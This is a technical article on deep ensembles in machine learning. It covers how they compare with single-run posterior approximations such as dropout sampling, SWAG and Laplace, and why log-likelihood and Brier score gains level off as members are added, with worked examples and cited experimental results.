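# How many members a deep ensemble needs, and how ensembles compare with single-model posterior approximations

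## Deep ensembles, single-model approximations and how their predictions are scored

A deep ensemble consists of M copies of the same neural network, called members. Each member starts from different random weights and is trained separately on the same data, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' predicted probabilities. Averaging usually raises accuracy and makes the predicted probabilities more trustworthy, but an ensemble takes M times as much compute as a single network. Researchers have therefore looked for alternatives that need only one training run. Most of these use ideas from Bayesian statistics, which replaces the single "right" setting of the weights with the posterior, a probability distribution over all settings given the training data and a prior.

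### Confident errors and two kinds of uncertainty

A neural classifier ends in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs (the logits) into probabilities that sum to one. A model can give a class a high softmax probability and still be uncertain about it. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained a small network on handwritten digits and then tested it on twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the remaining five as a 7. They also ran each image through the network 100 times, switching off random units each time. For the middle images, the probability of a 5 varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single run gives only one of those values, which may be close to 1. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy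 deep learning* that nobody questions a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class.

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and more training data will not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself. It arises because many settings of the weights fit the training data but disagree on other inputs, and more data can reduce it.

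If four networks each give two classes a probability of 0.5, their average prediction is 0.5 for each class. The average is the same if two of the networks give one class a probability of 1 and the other two give the other class a probability of 1. In both cases the average has an entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) of one bit. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, split that total into an aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual members, and an epistemic part, the remainder. The uncertainty is therefore all aleatoric in the first case and all epistemic in the second. A single network always has zero epistemic uncertainty by this measure, because its own entropy is the total. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall under either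 heading depending on the class of models and the input features.

### From an integral over weights to a finite average

In Bayesian terms, the prediction for an input x after training on data D is an average over every possible setting of the weights w, in which each setting counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For a network with millions of weights nobody can compute this integral, so every practical method replaces it with a finite average:

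p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) · [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_M)]

Ordinary training is the case M = 1, which uses a single setting of the weights. Sampled posteriors and deep ensembles use the same formula and differ only in where the weights w₁ to w_M come from. A sampled posterior draws them at random from an approximation to p(w | D), while a deep ensemble takes the final weights of M separate training runs.

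Researchers disagree about whether this makes a deep ensemble Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), who introduced the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, called it a non-Bayesian alternative. They pointed out that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is correct and averages only because the data cannot yet identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reply that the members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and one training objective, so with enough data they would also converge on a single hypothesis. In their view, the aim is to approximate the integral accurately, which does not require faithful posterior samples. Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function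 add little to the average, however probable both are. Separate training runs tend to settle in different modes (regions of weight space with low training loss), where the functions differ more.

They tested this on a regression problem small enough that 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, gave a near-exact answer. Fifty independently trained networks came closer to that answer than a standard variational approximation, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. This shows that an ensemble can approximate the integral well without sampling from the posterior, although a toy problem cannot establish that the same holds for a large image classifier.

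### The deep ensemble recipe

The procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, which most later work cites by its 2017 conference date, runs as follows.

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers already qualifies.
2. Give each of the M networks its own random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
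3. Train every network on the whole training set, in its own random order, with no communication between networks.
4. Optionally, add adversarial examples during training: copies of the inputs that the algorithm shifts slightly (by 1% of the input range) in the direction that raises the loss.
5. At test time, run the input through all M networks and average the probabilities with equal weights.

Step 3 differs from older practice. Ensembles of decision trees often train each tree on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the training set, to make the trees differ. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and deep networks do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made results worse in their experiments, and that random initialisation and shuffling produced enough variety without it. Adversarial training is now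 mostly omitted. It helped on some datasets, but the benefit shrank as M grew on one of their two digit-recognition benchmarks.

For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance instead of class probabilities. The ensemble's prediction is a mixture of M Gaussians, and the recipe uses a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance to approximate it. That variance includes both the disagreement between the members' means and the noise each member predicts.

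### Approximations built from one training run

**Dropout sampling.** Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to prevent overfitting, and practitioners normally disable it afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at test time, run the same input through the network T times with different units off each time, and average the results. They derive this as an approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model over functions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this Bayesian interpretation when the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, because a sensible posterior has to depend on the data. They find it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

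**Variational inference** gives each weight a mean and a variance, and training adjusts both to bring the resulting Gaussian as close as possible to the posterior. Each forward pass draws new weights from this Gaussian. Large networks trained this way tend to underfit. To counter this, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, started from an already trained network and reduced most of the penalty that ties the Gaussian to the prior by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. With the penalty this weak, the method follows the theory rather loosely.

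The **Laplace approximation** places a Gaussian around the trained weights, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. The exact curvature matrix is too large to store, so practical versions approximate it. K-FAC Laplace builds the approximation from small factors for each layer. Software such as *laplax* (2025) fits the Gaussian after training, without changing the network. The method predicts by averaging the network's outputs over weights sampled from the Gaussian, though some versions use a formula that needs only one forward pass.

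In **SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), described in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) continue training a network at a constant learning rate. They store the mean of the weights, the mean of their squares and the last K deviations from the running mean. These define a Gaussian, from which they draw 30 networks at test time. If a network uses batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the data, those statistics must be recomputed for every draw. On the large image benchmark ImageNet, they used a tenth of the training set each time to do this. Wilson and Izmailov combine several independent SWAG runs and call the method MultiSWAG.

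**Cyclical sampling.** *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) repeatedly raises and lowers the step size during a single training run. Large steps at the start of each cycle move the weights out of their current mode. Towards the end, the steps are small and include random noise, so that the saved weights approximate samples from the posterior around the new mode. Snapshot ensembles use the same kind of schedule without the noise and save one network per cycle. Fast geometric ensembling starts from a partly trained network and uses much shorter cycles (two to four passes through the data in Ashukha and colleagues' experiments), so its networks stay close together. Cyclical sampling and snapshot ensembles are only loosely "single-model" methods because, although they use one training run, they are designed to visit several modes.

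### Log-likelihood, Brier score and temperature

The log-likelihood of a classifier is the average, over n test examples, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer:

LL = (1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A perfect classifier has a log-likelihood of 0, and assigning probability zero to even one correct answer drives the score to minus infinity. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, reverses the sign, so lower is better. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is again better, but the score is bounded, so one very bad prediction cannot dominate it. The NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and Ashukha and colleagues divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes its values very small on ImageNet,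 which has 1,000 classes.

Both scores depend on how confident a network is overall, and one number can change that. Temperature scaling divides all logits z by a temperature T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. The user picks the T that gives the highest log-likelihood on held-out data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this to be the simplest way to correct overconfident networks and often the most effective. For an ensemble, the logarithms of the averaged probabilities can replace the logits. Ashukha and colleagues introduced the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at this best temperature.

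Take two classifiers that each choose between two classes. Classifier A always gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99 and is right 80% of the time. Classifier B always gives 0.70 and is right 75% of the time. With natural logarithms, A's log-likelihood is 0.8 · log 0.99 + 0.2 · log 0.01 = −0.93. If the held-out data contain the same share of errors, the best temperature brings each classifier's confidence into line with its accuracy:

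| Classifier | Temperature | Probability of preferred class | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 1 | 0.99 | −0.93 | 0.196 |
| B, as trained | 1 | 0.70 | −0.57 | 0.190 |
| A, best temperature | 3.31 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.160 |
| B, best temperature | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.56 | 0.188 |

As trained, B wins on both scores. At the best temperature A wins on both, as its higher accuracy would lead one to expect.

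The same reversal happens with real networks. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of a deep ensemble a differently cropped version of the image. This worsened the log-likelihood, but after temperature scaling, the ensemble with varied crops beat the plain one. Ensembles also tend to start nearer their optimal temperature than single networks do, so tuning the temperature alone could give a single network part of their raw advantage. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that log-likelihoods are comparable only at the optimal temperature. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) likewise treats overall confidence as a confounder that can hide real differences between models.

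Tuning T on the same examples used for scoring would inflate every method's score. Ashukha and colleagues therefore split the test set into random halves, tune on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average over five such splits. The measure still relies on the held-out data resembling the data the model will be used on. When Maddox and colleagues tested networks on images from a different source than the training set, temperature scaling was no longer effective.

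### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-probabilities

The deep ensemble recipe averages the members' probabilities. One could also average their log-probabilities, or equivalently their logits, and rescale the result to sum to one, which gives a normalized geometric mean. The two methods can give quite different answers. If one member gives a class 0.99 in a two-class problem and another gives it 0.50, averaging the probabilities yields 0.745, while averaging the log-probabilities yields about 0.91 because the confident member has much more influence. This helps if the confident member is right, but if it is wrong, the true class gets 0.09 instead of 0.255, and the log-likelihood on that example falls from −1.37 to −2.39.

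Both results differ from the average of the members' own log-likelihoods, which describes how well a typical member does alone. When the class in the example is correct, the two members score −0.01 and −0.69, an average of −0.35, while the ensemble with averaged probabilities scores −0.29. The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms, so an ensemble never scores worse than the average of its members, though it can score worse than its best member. From here on, "averaging" means averaging probabilities.

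### What M members cost

A deep ensemble of M networks needs M times the training computation and storage of one network, and M forward passes for every prediction. Because the members never interact, M machines can train them in the time one machine needs for a single network. The forward passes can also run in parallel, but the total computation stays the same. Thuy and Benoit give a sorting station as an example of where these demands matter, since its classifier has to keep pace with a conveyor belt and may have to run on a small device beside it.

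The rivals save on different items:

| Method | Training | Stored | What changes between forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M full runs | M sets of weights | the member |
| Dropout sampling | one run with dropout | one set of weights | which units are off |
| Variational inference | one run with twice the parameters | a mean and a variance per weight | weights drawn from the fitted Gaussian |
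| Laplace | one run plus a curvature estimate | one set of weights plus the curvature | weights drawn from the Gaussian; a single pass in closed-form versions |
| SWAG | one run, usually extended | K + 2 vectors the size of the network | weights drawn from the Gaussian |
| Snapshot ensembles, fast geometric ensembling | one long run | one set of weights per cycle | the saved network |
| Cyclical sampling | one long run | one or more sets of weights per cycle | the saved network |

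Every method in the table except the closed-form versions of Laplace needs one forward pass for each term in its average. A SWAG prediction from 30 samples therefore takes six times as many forward passes as a prediction from a deep ensemble of five.

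## Why the log-likelihood of an ensemble levels off

Each new member of a deep ensemble takes as much compute to train as the first but usually improves the log-likelihood by less than the one before it. For a given test image, training the network from a new seed amounts to drawing a set of class probabilities at random. The ensemble's prediction is the average of these draws, which settles at a fixed value as members are added. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, reserve the name "deep ensemble" for that fixed value, the expected output over all random initialisations, which M trained networks only estimate. Once the estimate is close, further members hardly change the prediction, so the log-likelihood levels off.

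### The ensemble against its average member

The NLL and the Brier score are both convex functions of the predicted probabilities, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph of the loss never runs below the graph. For any convex loss L and any predictions p₁ to p_M, Jensen's inequality gives

L((p₁ + … + p_M)/M) ≤ (L(p₁) + … + L(p_M))/M

The left side is the loss of the ensemble and the right side is the average loss of its members. The difference between them is the spread, which is zero if all members agree and grows as their predictions move apart. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that for the Brier score, the spread is exactly the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives the same identity for yes-or-no forecasts and credits it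 to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

With the NLL, the spread also depends on which class is correct. In the earlier example, where two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 to a class, the spread is only 0.06 if that class is correct. If the other class is correct, the members' average NLL is 2.65 and the ensemble's is 1.37, so the spread is 1.28. The Brier spread is 0.12 in both cases. Averaging therefore improves the log-likelihood most on examples where some members are confidently wrong and others are not.

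### Why another member does not hurt on average

Jensen's inequality compares an ensemble with its single members. It leaves open whether six members beat five. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, answer this with a short argument. For three predictions a, b and c,

(a + b + c)/3 = ⅓ · [(a + b)/2 + (a + c)/2 + (b + c)/2]

An ensemble of three networks is the average of the three ensembles of two formed by leaving out one member, and the same pattern holds for any ensemble size M. By Jensen's inequality, the full ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of these smaller ensembles. Removing a member at random therefore never lowers the loss on average, for any fixed set of networks, however different they are.

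The theorem adds one condition, that the members are exchangeable: shuffling their order does not change the joint distribution of their predictions. All ensembles of M − 1 members then have the same expected loss, and it follows that

E[loss with M members] ≤ E[loss with M − 1 members]

Networks that differ only in their independent random seeds meet the condition, but boosted models do not, because each is trained in response to the earlier ones. Members can fail the condition even if each has the same distribution on its own. Suppose the first two members are independent and the third is a copy of the first. Mattei and Garreau show that adding the copy cannot lower the expected loss and may raise it, because the first network then counts twice.

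The expectation is over random seeds, so adding a sixth network can still make a particular ensemble of five worse. The theorem applies to each test example separately, so it holds for every test set, including out-of-distribution data and examples that the ensemble gets wrong.

A stronger version also limits how small the improvement can be. If the loss curves upward everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola, then the M-th member lowers the expected loss by at least a constant times

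(1 − ρ) · V / (M · (M − 1))

Here V is the total variance of one member's prediction and ρ is the correlation between two members' predictions. ρ is 0 for independent members and 1 for identical copies, so adding copies brings no guaranteed gain. The denominator is 2 for the second member, 20 for the fifth and 90 for the tenth. The bound can be exact for squared error, so the returns from later members can shrink that quickly.

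### Accuracy can fall while the log-likelihood improves

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct class has the highest predicted probability. It jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so the corresponding loss is not convex and the theorem does not apply to it.

Mattei and Garreau demonstrate the difference on photographs of skin lesions. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,548 images to tell melanomas from benign keratoses, then tested it on 443 others. Their ensemble came from dropout sampling, which also produces exchangeable predictions. They repeated the averaging 500 times for each ensemble size. The NLL fell steadily as the ensemble grew, but accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear trend. They also split the images by whether a very large ensemble would classify them correctly. Accuracy rose with M on the images it would get right and fell on the others, while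 the NLL fell in both groups.

The accuracy falls because of images that most, but not all, members misclassify. If each member has a 40% chance of classifying an image correctly, a large ensemble almost always follows the majority and is wrong, so it does worse than a single member. Its NLL can still improve, because it is less confident in the wrong answer than some of its members are.

Probst and Boulesteix (2017), in *To tune or not to tune the number of trees*, analysed the same effect in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that vote on the class. They construct an example with six test cases that a single tree gets wrong with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.60. The expected error rate is 27.5% for one tree and 22.8% for seven, then rises towards 33.3% as more trees are added, because a very large forest always gets the last two cases wrong. The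 error rate falls at first because seven trees are enough to classify the four easy cases correctly almost every time, while the two hard cases need many more trees before the vote is almost always wrong.

They also checked how often this happens in practice by growing 1,000 forests of 2,000 trees each on 149 two-class datasets. In 15 datasets, the error rate ended at least half a percentage point above its lowest earlier value, and 14 of those 15 were among the smaller datasets. The Brier score and the log loss fell on every dataset. A dip in the accuracy curve is therefore a poor reason to stop adding members, particularly if the predicted probabilities matter.

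### The Brier score: variance divided by M

For the Brier score, the distance from the asymptote has an exact formula. Take one test example and one class. Let y be 1 if the class is correct and 0 if it is not. The probability that a randomly seeded member gives to this class has some mean μ and variance v. Because the seeds are independent, the average of M members, written p̄, has the same mean μ but a variance of only v/M. The expected square of a random quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance, so

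E[(p̄ − y)²] = (μ − y)² + v/M

Adding this up over the classes and averaging over the test examples gives

expected Brier score with M members = asymptote + V/M

where V is the total variance over the classes, averaged over the examples. A single network scores V above the asymptote, so V is everything that adding members can gain. An ensemble of M leaves V/M of it and captures the remaining share, 1 − 1/M. Two members capture 50% of the attainable gain, five capture 80%, ten capture 90% and twenty capture 95%.

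These percentages are the same for every architecture and dataset, but V varies and may be too small to justify even a second member. Probst and Boulesteix derived the formula for two-class forests, where a case that one tree gets wrong with probability ε has an expected score of ε² + ε(1 − ε)/M. If ε is 0.3, the expected score is 0.30 for one tree and 0.132 for five, and it approaches 0.09 as more trees are added. They point out that their proofs don't require the members to be trees.

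### The log-likelihood: an approximate law

The NLL involves only p, the probability that a member gives to the correct class. Let μ and σ² now stand for the mean and variance of p over random seeds. With M members, the average p̄ is close to μ, and a Taylor expansion around μ gives

−log p̄ = −log μ − (p̄ − μ)/μ + (p̄ − μ)²/(2μ²) − …

The first term is constant. The second is zero on average, because the mean of p̄ is μ. In the third, the expected value of (p̄ − μ)² is the variance of the average, σ²/M. This leads to the result that Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, state as their Proposition 1:

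E[NLL with M members] = −log μ + σ²/(2Mμ²) + terms of order 1/M²

The asymptote is −log μ, and the gap above it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M. The proof assumes that the members are independent and that the probability of the correct class has a lower limit above zero. Lobacheva and colleagues argue that real networks satisfy the second condition because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. The sum over a test set has the same form, a constant plus another constant divided by M.

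A general expansion by Mattei and Garreau connects this to the Brier law. For any smooth loss, the leading part of the gap is half the loss's curvature at the limiting prediction, multiplied by the variance and divided by M. Squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so a given variance always adds the same amount to the gap at a given M. The curvature of −log p is 1/p², so the same variance adds 100 times as much when the members give the correct class an average probability of 0.09 as when they give it 0.9.

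The calibrated log-likelihood is harder to analyse because the best temperature can change with the number of members. Lobacheva and colleagues first fix the temperature and apply it to every member before averaging. The proposition then holds for the rescaled probabilities, so each temperature has its own curve of the form c + b/M. The calibrated score at each M is the value of the lowest curve there. When M is large, this is the curve with the lowest limit, so the calibrated score approaches that limit at the same 1/M rate.

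Ashukha and colleagues apply the temperature after averaging instead. The loss may then no longer be convex in the averaged probabilities, and *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* reports cases where the NLL at a fixed high temperature rises with M. At the best temperature, the two procedures gave similar scores, and the calibrated curve was irregular only for small networks trained without regularisation.

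### Two worked examples

Proposition 1 describes large M, but most ensembles have between two and ten members. Two invented cases, with calculated rather than measured figures, show how good the approximation is at that size.

In the first case, each member assigns the correct class a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance. The mean is 0.6, so the NLL approaches −log 0.6 = 0.511 as members are added. One member has an expected NLL of 0.655. With two members, the average probability is 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.6 half the time and 0.3 a quarter of the time, so the expected NLL is 0.583. With five members, it is 0.538.

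In the second case, each member has a 90% chance of being confidently wrong, giving the correct class a probability of 0.001, and a 10% chance of giving it 0.9. A single member has an expected NLL of 6.23. As members are added, the mean probability of the correct class approaches 0.0909 and the ensemble's NLL approaches 2.40.

| M | Share of Brier gain, either case | NLL, first case | Share of NLL gain | NLL, second case | Share of NLL gain |
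|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.655 | 0% | 6.23 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.583 | 50% | 5.74 | 13% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.538 | 81% | 4.72 | 39% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.524 | 91% | 3.76 | 64.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.517 | 96% | 2.95 | 86% |
| No limit | 100% | 0.511 | 100% | 2.40 | 100% |

The first case follows the Brier percentages almost exactly, and Proposition 1 describes it well. The formula predicts a gap of 0.125/M, or 0.025 at M = 5, and the true gap is 0.027. In the second case, the formula predicts a gap of 0.44 at M = 10, but the true gap is 1.36. The terms of order 1/M² and higher are still large there because the average of ten members is often far from its mean.

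The log-likelihood levels off late because small ensembles often have no correct member. An ensemble in which every member is wrong gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 and has an NLL of 6.91, regardless of its size. The chance of this is 81% with two members, 59% with five, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. In an ensemble of ten, a single correct member raises the average probability to 0.0909, the value it approaches as the ensemble grows. The Brier score is less sensitive because it penalizes a probability of 0.001 only slightly more than one of 0.09.

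A few examples of the second kind can make the NLL of a whole test set level off more slowly. The attainable gain is 3.83 on each of them and 0.14 on each example of the first kind. If 4% of a test set is of the second kind and the rest is of the first, the second kind accounts for more than half of the total gain. Five members then achieve 59% of that gain instead of 81%, and ten achieve 77% instead of 91%. This is one way a measured NLL curve can fall more slowly than 1/M over the first few members, as the fitted curves of Lobacheva and colleagues do.

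Random forests are an extreme example, because each tree votes 0 or 1. On the two-class datasets of Probst and Boulesteix, going from 11 trees to 2,000 lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.068 and the log loss by 2.38. They scored each case using only the trees that had not trained on it, which left about four votes out of 11, so the correct class sometimes got none. Software avoids taking the logarithm of zero by adding a tiny constant such as 10⁻¹⁵, and a case with no correct votes then has a log loss of about 34.5. Even a handful of such cases would dominate the average. A softmax network never gives the correct class a probability of exactly zero, but a very overconfident one comes closer to doing so.

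### Errors that every member shares

In the second worked example, an infinite ensemble still gives the correct class a probability of only 9%. Adding members brings the prediction closer to μ, the average over seeds, but doesn't change μ. All members share the same training data, labels and architecture, so any errors these cause in the typical member remain even in an infinite ensemble.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, clarify this limit by separating three sources of error. The first is the randomness of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The second is the choice of training set, since a different sample would have produced different networks. The third is bias, the amount by which the average prediction over all training sets and seeds differs from the truth. A deep ensemble averages over only the first source. Adlam and Pennington (2020),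 in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, likewise split the variance of a simplified network into parts due to the initial parameters, the data and their interaction.

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the effect of bias with a regression problem. On the left of the input range the true curve is hard to learn and the data contain almost no noise, while on the right the curve is simple and the data are noisy. Regularisation makes the members of an ensemble trained on these data miss the curve on the left in much the same way. Because their predictions are similar, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low, and their errors are wrongly modelled as noise. Adding members would make the ensemble's estimate of this wrong curve more precise.

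*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) compares the disagreement between networks caused by seeds with the disagreement caused by changes in the data. The comparison uses one ensemble trained on the full data and further ensembles trained on randomly reweighted versions of it. Across several classification tasks, seeds caused the larger part of the disagreement. This suggests that a deep ensemble averages away most of the variation that retraining on fresh data would reveal. The comparison does not measure bias, because reweighting the data cannot expose an error that every version of the network makes.

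For classifiers under the log loss, theorists measure bias from the normalized geometric mean of the predictions, which is their natural centre. In *Ensembling over Classifiers*, Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) prove that averaging log-probabilities reduces the variance and leaves this bias unchanged, whereas averaging probabilities can raise or lower the bias. It fell in their experiments, and they suggest that this partly explains why ensembles of classifiers work well. A deep ensemble, which averages probabilities, may therefore reduce this bias as well as the variance, but its loss still levels off at −log μ as members are added.

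Ensemble members can be independent and still share errors. They are independent on each test example, meaning that once the data and the example are fixed, the outcome of one seed carries no information about the outcome of another. Their errors coincide across a test set because some examples are hard for every seed. If each network has a 2% chance of error on 90% of examples and an 80% chance on the other 10%, the errors of two independently seeded networks have a correlation of 0.62 over the test set.

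Two studies from 2026 measured such overlap in fine-tuned models, which start from the same pretrained weights and so probably differ less than networks trained from scratch. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares language models trained to judge other models' answers. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

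*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) identifies the individual test items behind this kind of overlap. The team trained adapters, small sets of extra weights for a pretrained model, with three new seeds at each of several training-set sizes. Eighteen of the 1,000 test items were missed by every one of these adapters. The adapter that the team had submitted to the competition made 35 errors, including these 18. A different seed could correct the other 17, so those are the errors that an ensemble might average away.

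## How fast measured ensembles level off, and how to predict it from a few members

Theory gives the shape of the curve for large M, but we need experiments to find how far a particular network starts above its asymptote and how quickly the first ten or twenty members close that gap.

### Early results on ImageNet and on corrupted images

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues scored ensembles of one to ten Inception networks, a type of convolutional image classifier, on ImageNet. They divided the Brier score by the number of classes, but the table below omits that division.

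| M | Share of images misclassified | NLL | Brier score | Brier score predicted from M = 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 | |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 | |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 19.3% | 0.818 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 | 0.276 |

The last column shows predictions from the exact law for the Brier score, asymptote + V/M, fitted to the first two rows. A second member removes half of V, so V is 2 × (0.317 − 0.294) = 0.046 and the asymptote is 0.271. Two networks are enough here to predict the score of a ten-member ensemble to within 0.001.

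The same calculation for the NLL gives 0.793 at M = 10, slightly above the measured 0.789, so the second member provided a little less than half of the attainable gain. But the first five members lowered the NLL by 0.150 and the next five by only 0.020, which fits the recommended default of M = 5.

Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested ensembles on inputs that differ from the training data. They trained residual networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the median NLL was 1.12 for a single network and 0.65 for an ensemble of ten. Temperature scaling tuned on clean images lowered the single network's median only to 0.87. On ImageNet, the medians were 2.91 for the single network, 2.45 for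 the ensemble and 2.84 for the single network with temperature scaling.

They also varied the ensemble size on CIFAR-10. Scores kept improving up to 50 members, but five gave most of the gain. This agrees with the Brier law, under which five members give 82% of the improvement from one member to fifty.

Corruption can still change V, the total gain available from ensembling. On corrupted ImageNet, ten members lowered the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.667, so V is about 0.073, compared with 0.046 for the Inception networks on clean images. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and the law applies to means, not medians. If the comparison holds, going from five to ten members lowers the Brier score by about 0.007 on the corrupted images and 0.005 on the clean ones, which gives someone who expects degraded inputs a reason to train more members.

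### The power law of Lobacheva and colleagues

Lobacheva and colleagues measured the curve in much more detail and fitted it with a power law:

NLL with M members ≈ c + b · M^a

Here c is the asymptote and b is the gap between a single network and the asymptote. The exponent a is negative and sets how quickly the gap closes. The 1/M law corresponds to a = −1.

They trained two convolutional architectures, VGG16 and WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. The standard networks have 15.3 million parameters (VGG) and 36.8 million (WideResNet). They also trained networks of other widths, from much narrower ones to ones with eight times as many parameters. For each width, they tuned the learning rate and regularisation, then trained the networks for 200 passes through the data.

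Lobacheva and colleagues trained at least 64 VGGs or 12 WideResNets at each width, and more at narrow widths, where their rule requires as many as 512 networks at 1/64 of the standard size. For each ensemble size M, they divided the pool into ensembles with no members in common and averaged the NLL over them. They fitted only sizes with at least three ensembles, so a pool of 64 networks allows sizes up to M = 21 and a pool of 12 only up to M = 4. The fits for large WideResNets therefore estimate three parameters from very few points, and Lobacheva and colleagues describe them as slightly unstable.

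For the standard VGG on CIFAR-100, the fit to the raw NLL has a = −0.83, b = 0.83 and c = 0.81. The fit to the calibrated NLL (the negative of the calibrated log-likelihood) has a = −0.74, b = 0.31 and c = 0.80. Both curves match the measurements closely, with typical errors of 0.003 and 0.0004 respectively. The values below come from these two fits, so those for M = 50 and M = 100 are extrapolations beyond the measured range.

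| M | Raw NLL | Calibrated NLL | Calibrated gain from one more member | Share of calibrated gain reached | Share if the gap shrank as 1/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.11 | 0.124 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.048 | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.012 | 70% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.004 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.001 | 89% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.0002 | 94% | 98% |
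| 100 | 0.83 | 0.81 | below 0.0001 | 97% | 99% |

By this fit, reaching 90% of the calibrated gain takes about 22 members, compared with 10 under the 1/M law. Reaching 95% takes about 57, compared with 20.

These counts depend heavily on the asymptote, which nobody can measure directly. If the true asymptote were 0.81 instead of 0.80, the same curve would reach 90% of the gain with 16 members. The fitted asymptote may also be slightly too low. In theory, the curve eventually follows 1/M, so a fit that keeps the exponent at −0.74 overestimates the gain left for very large ensembles. The figure of 22 is therefore more likely too high than too low.

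NeurIPS reviewers of *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* raised some of these doubts. One noted that the exponent is close to −1 and that many functions would look like this over a short range, and asked why a power law was the right choice. The same reviewer said that each architecture seems to have its own power law, so exploring the curve could take more work than the prediction saves. Another reviewer wanted a dataset with larger images.

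The appendix of *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* includes a check on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 networks that Ashukha and colleagues released. Power laws fitted both the raw and the calibrated curves well. The main argument for using a power law is that one fitted to small ensembles also predicts the results of larger ones. That is useful evidence, but comparing it with other formulas, such as a 1/M curve with an added 1/M² term, would be a harder test.

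### How temperature changes the curve

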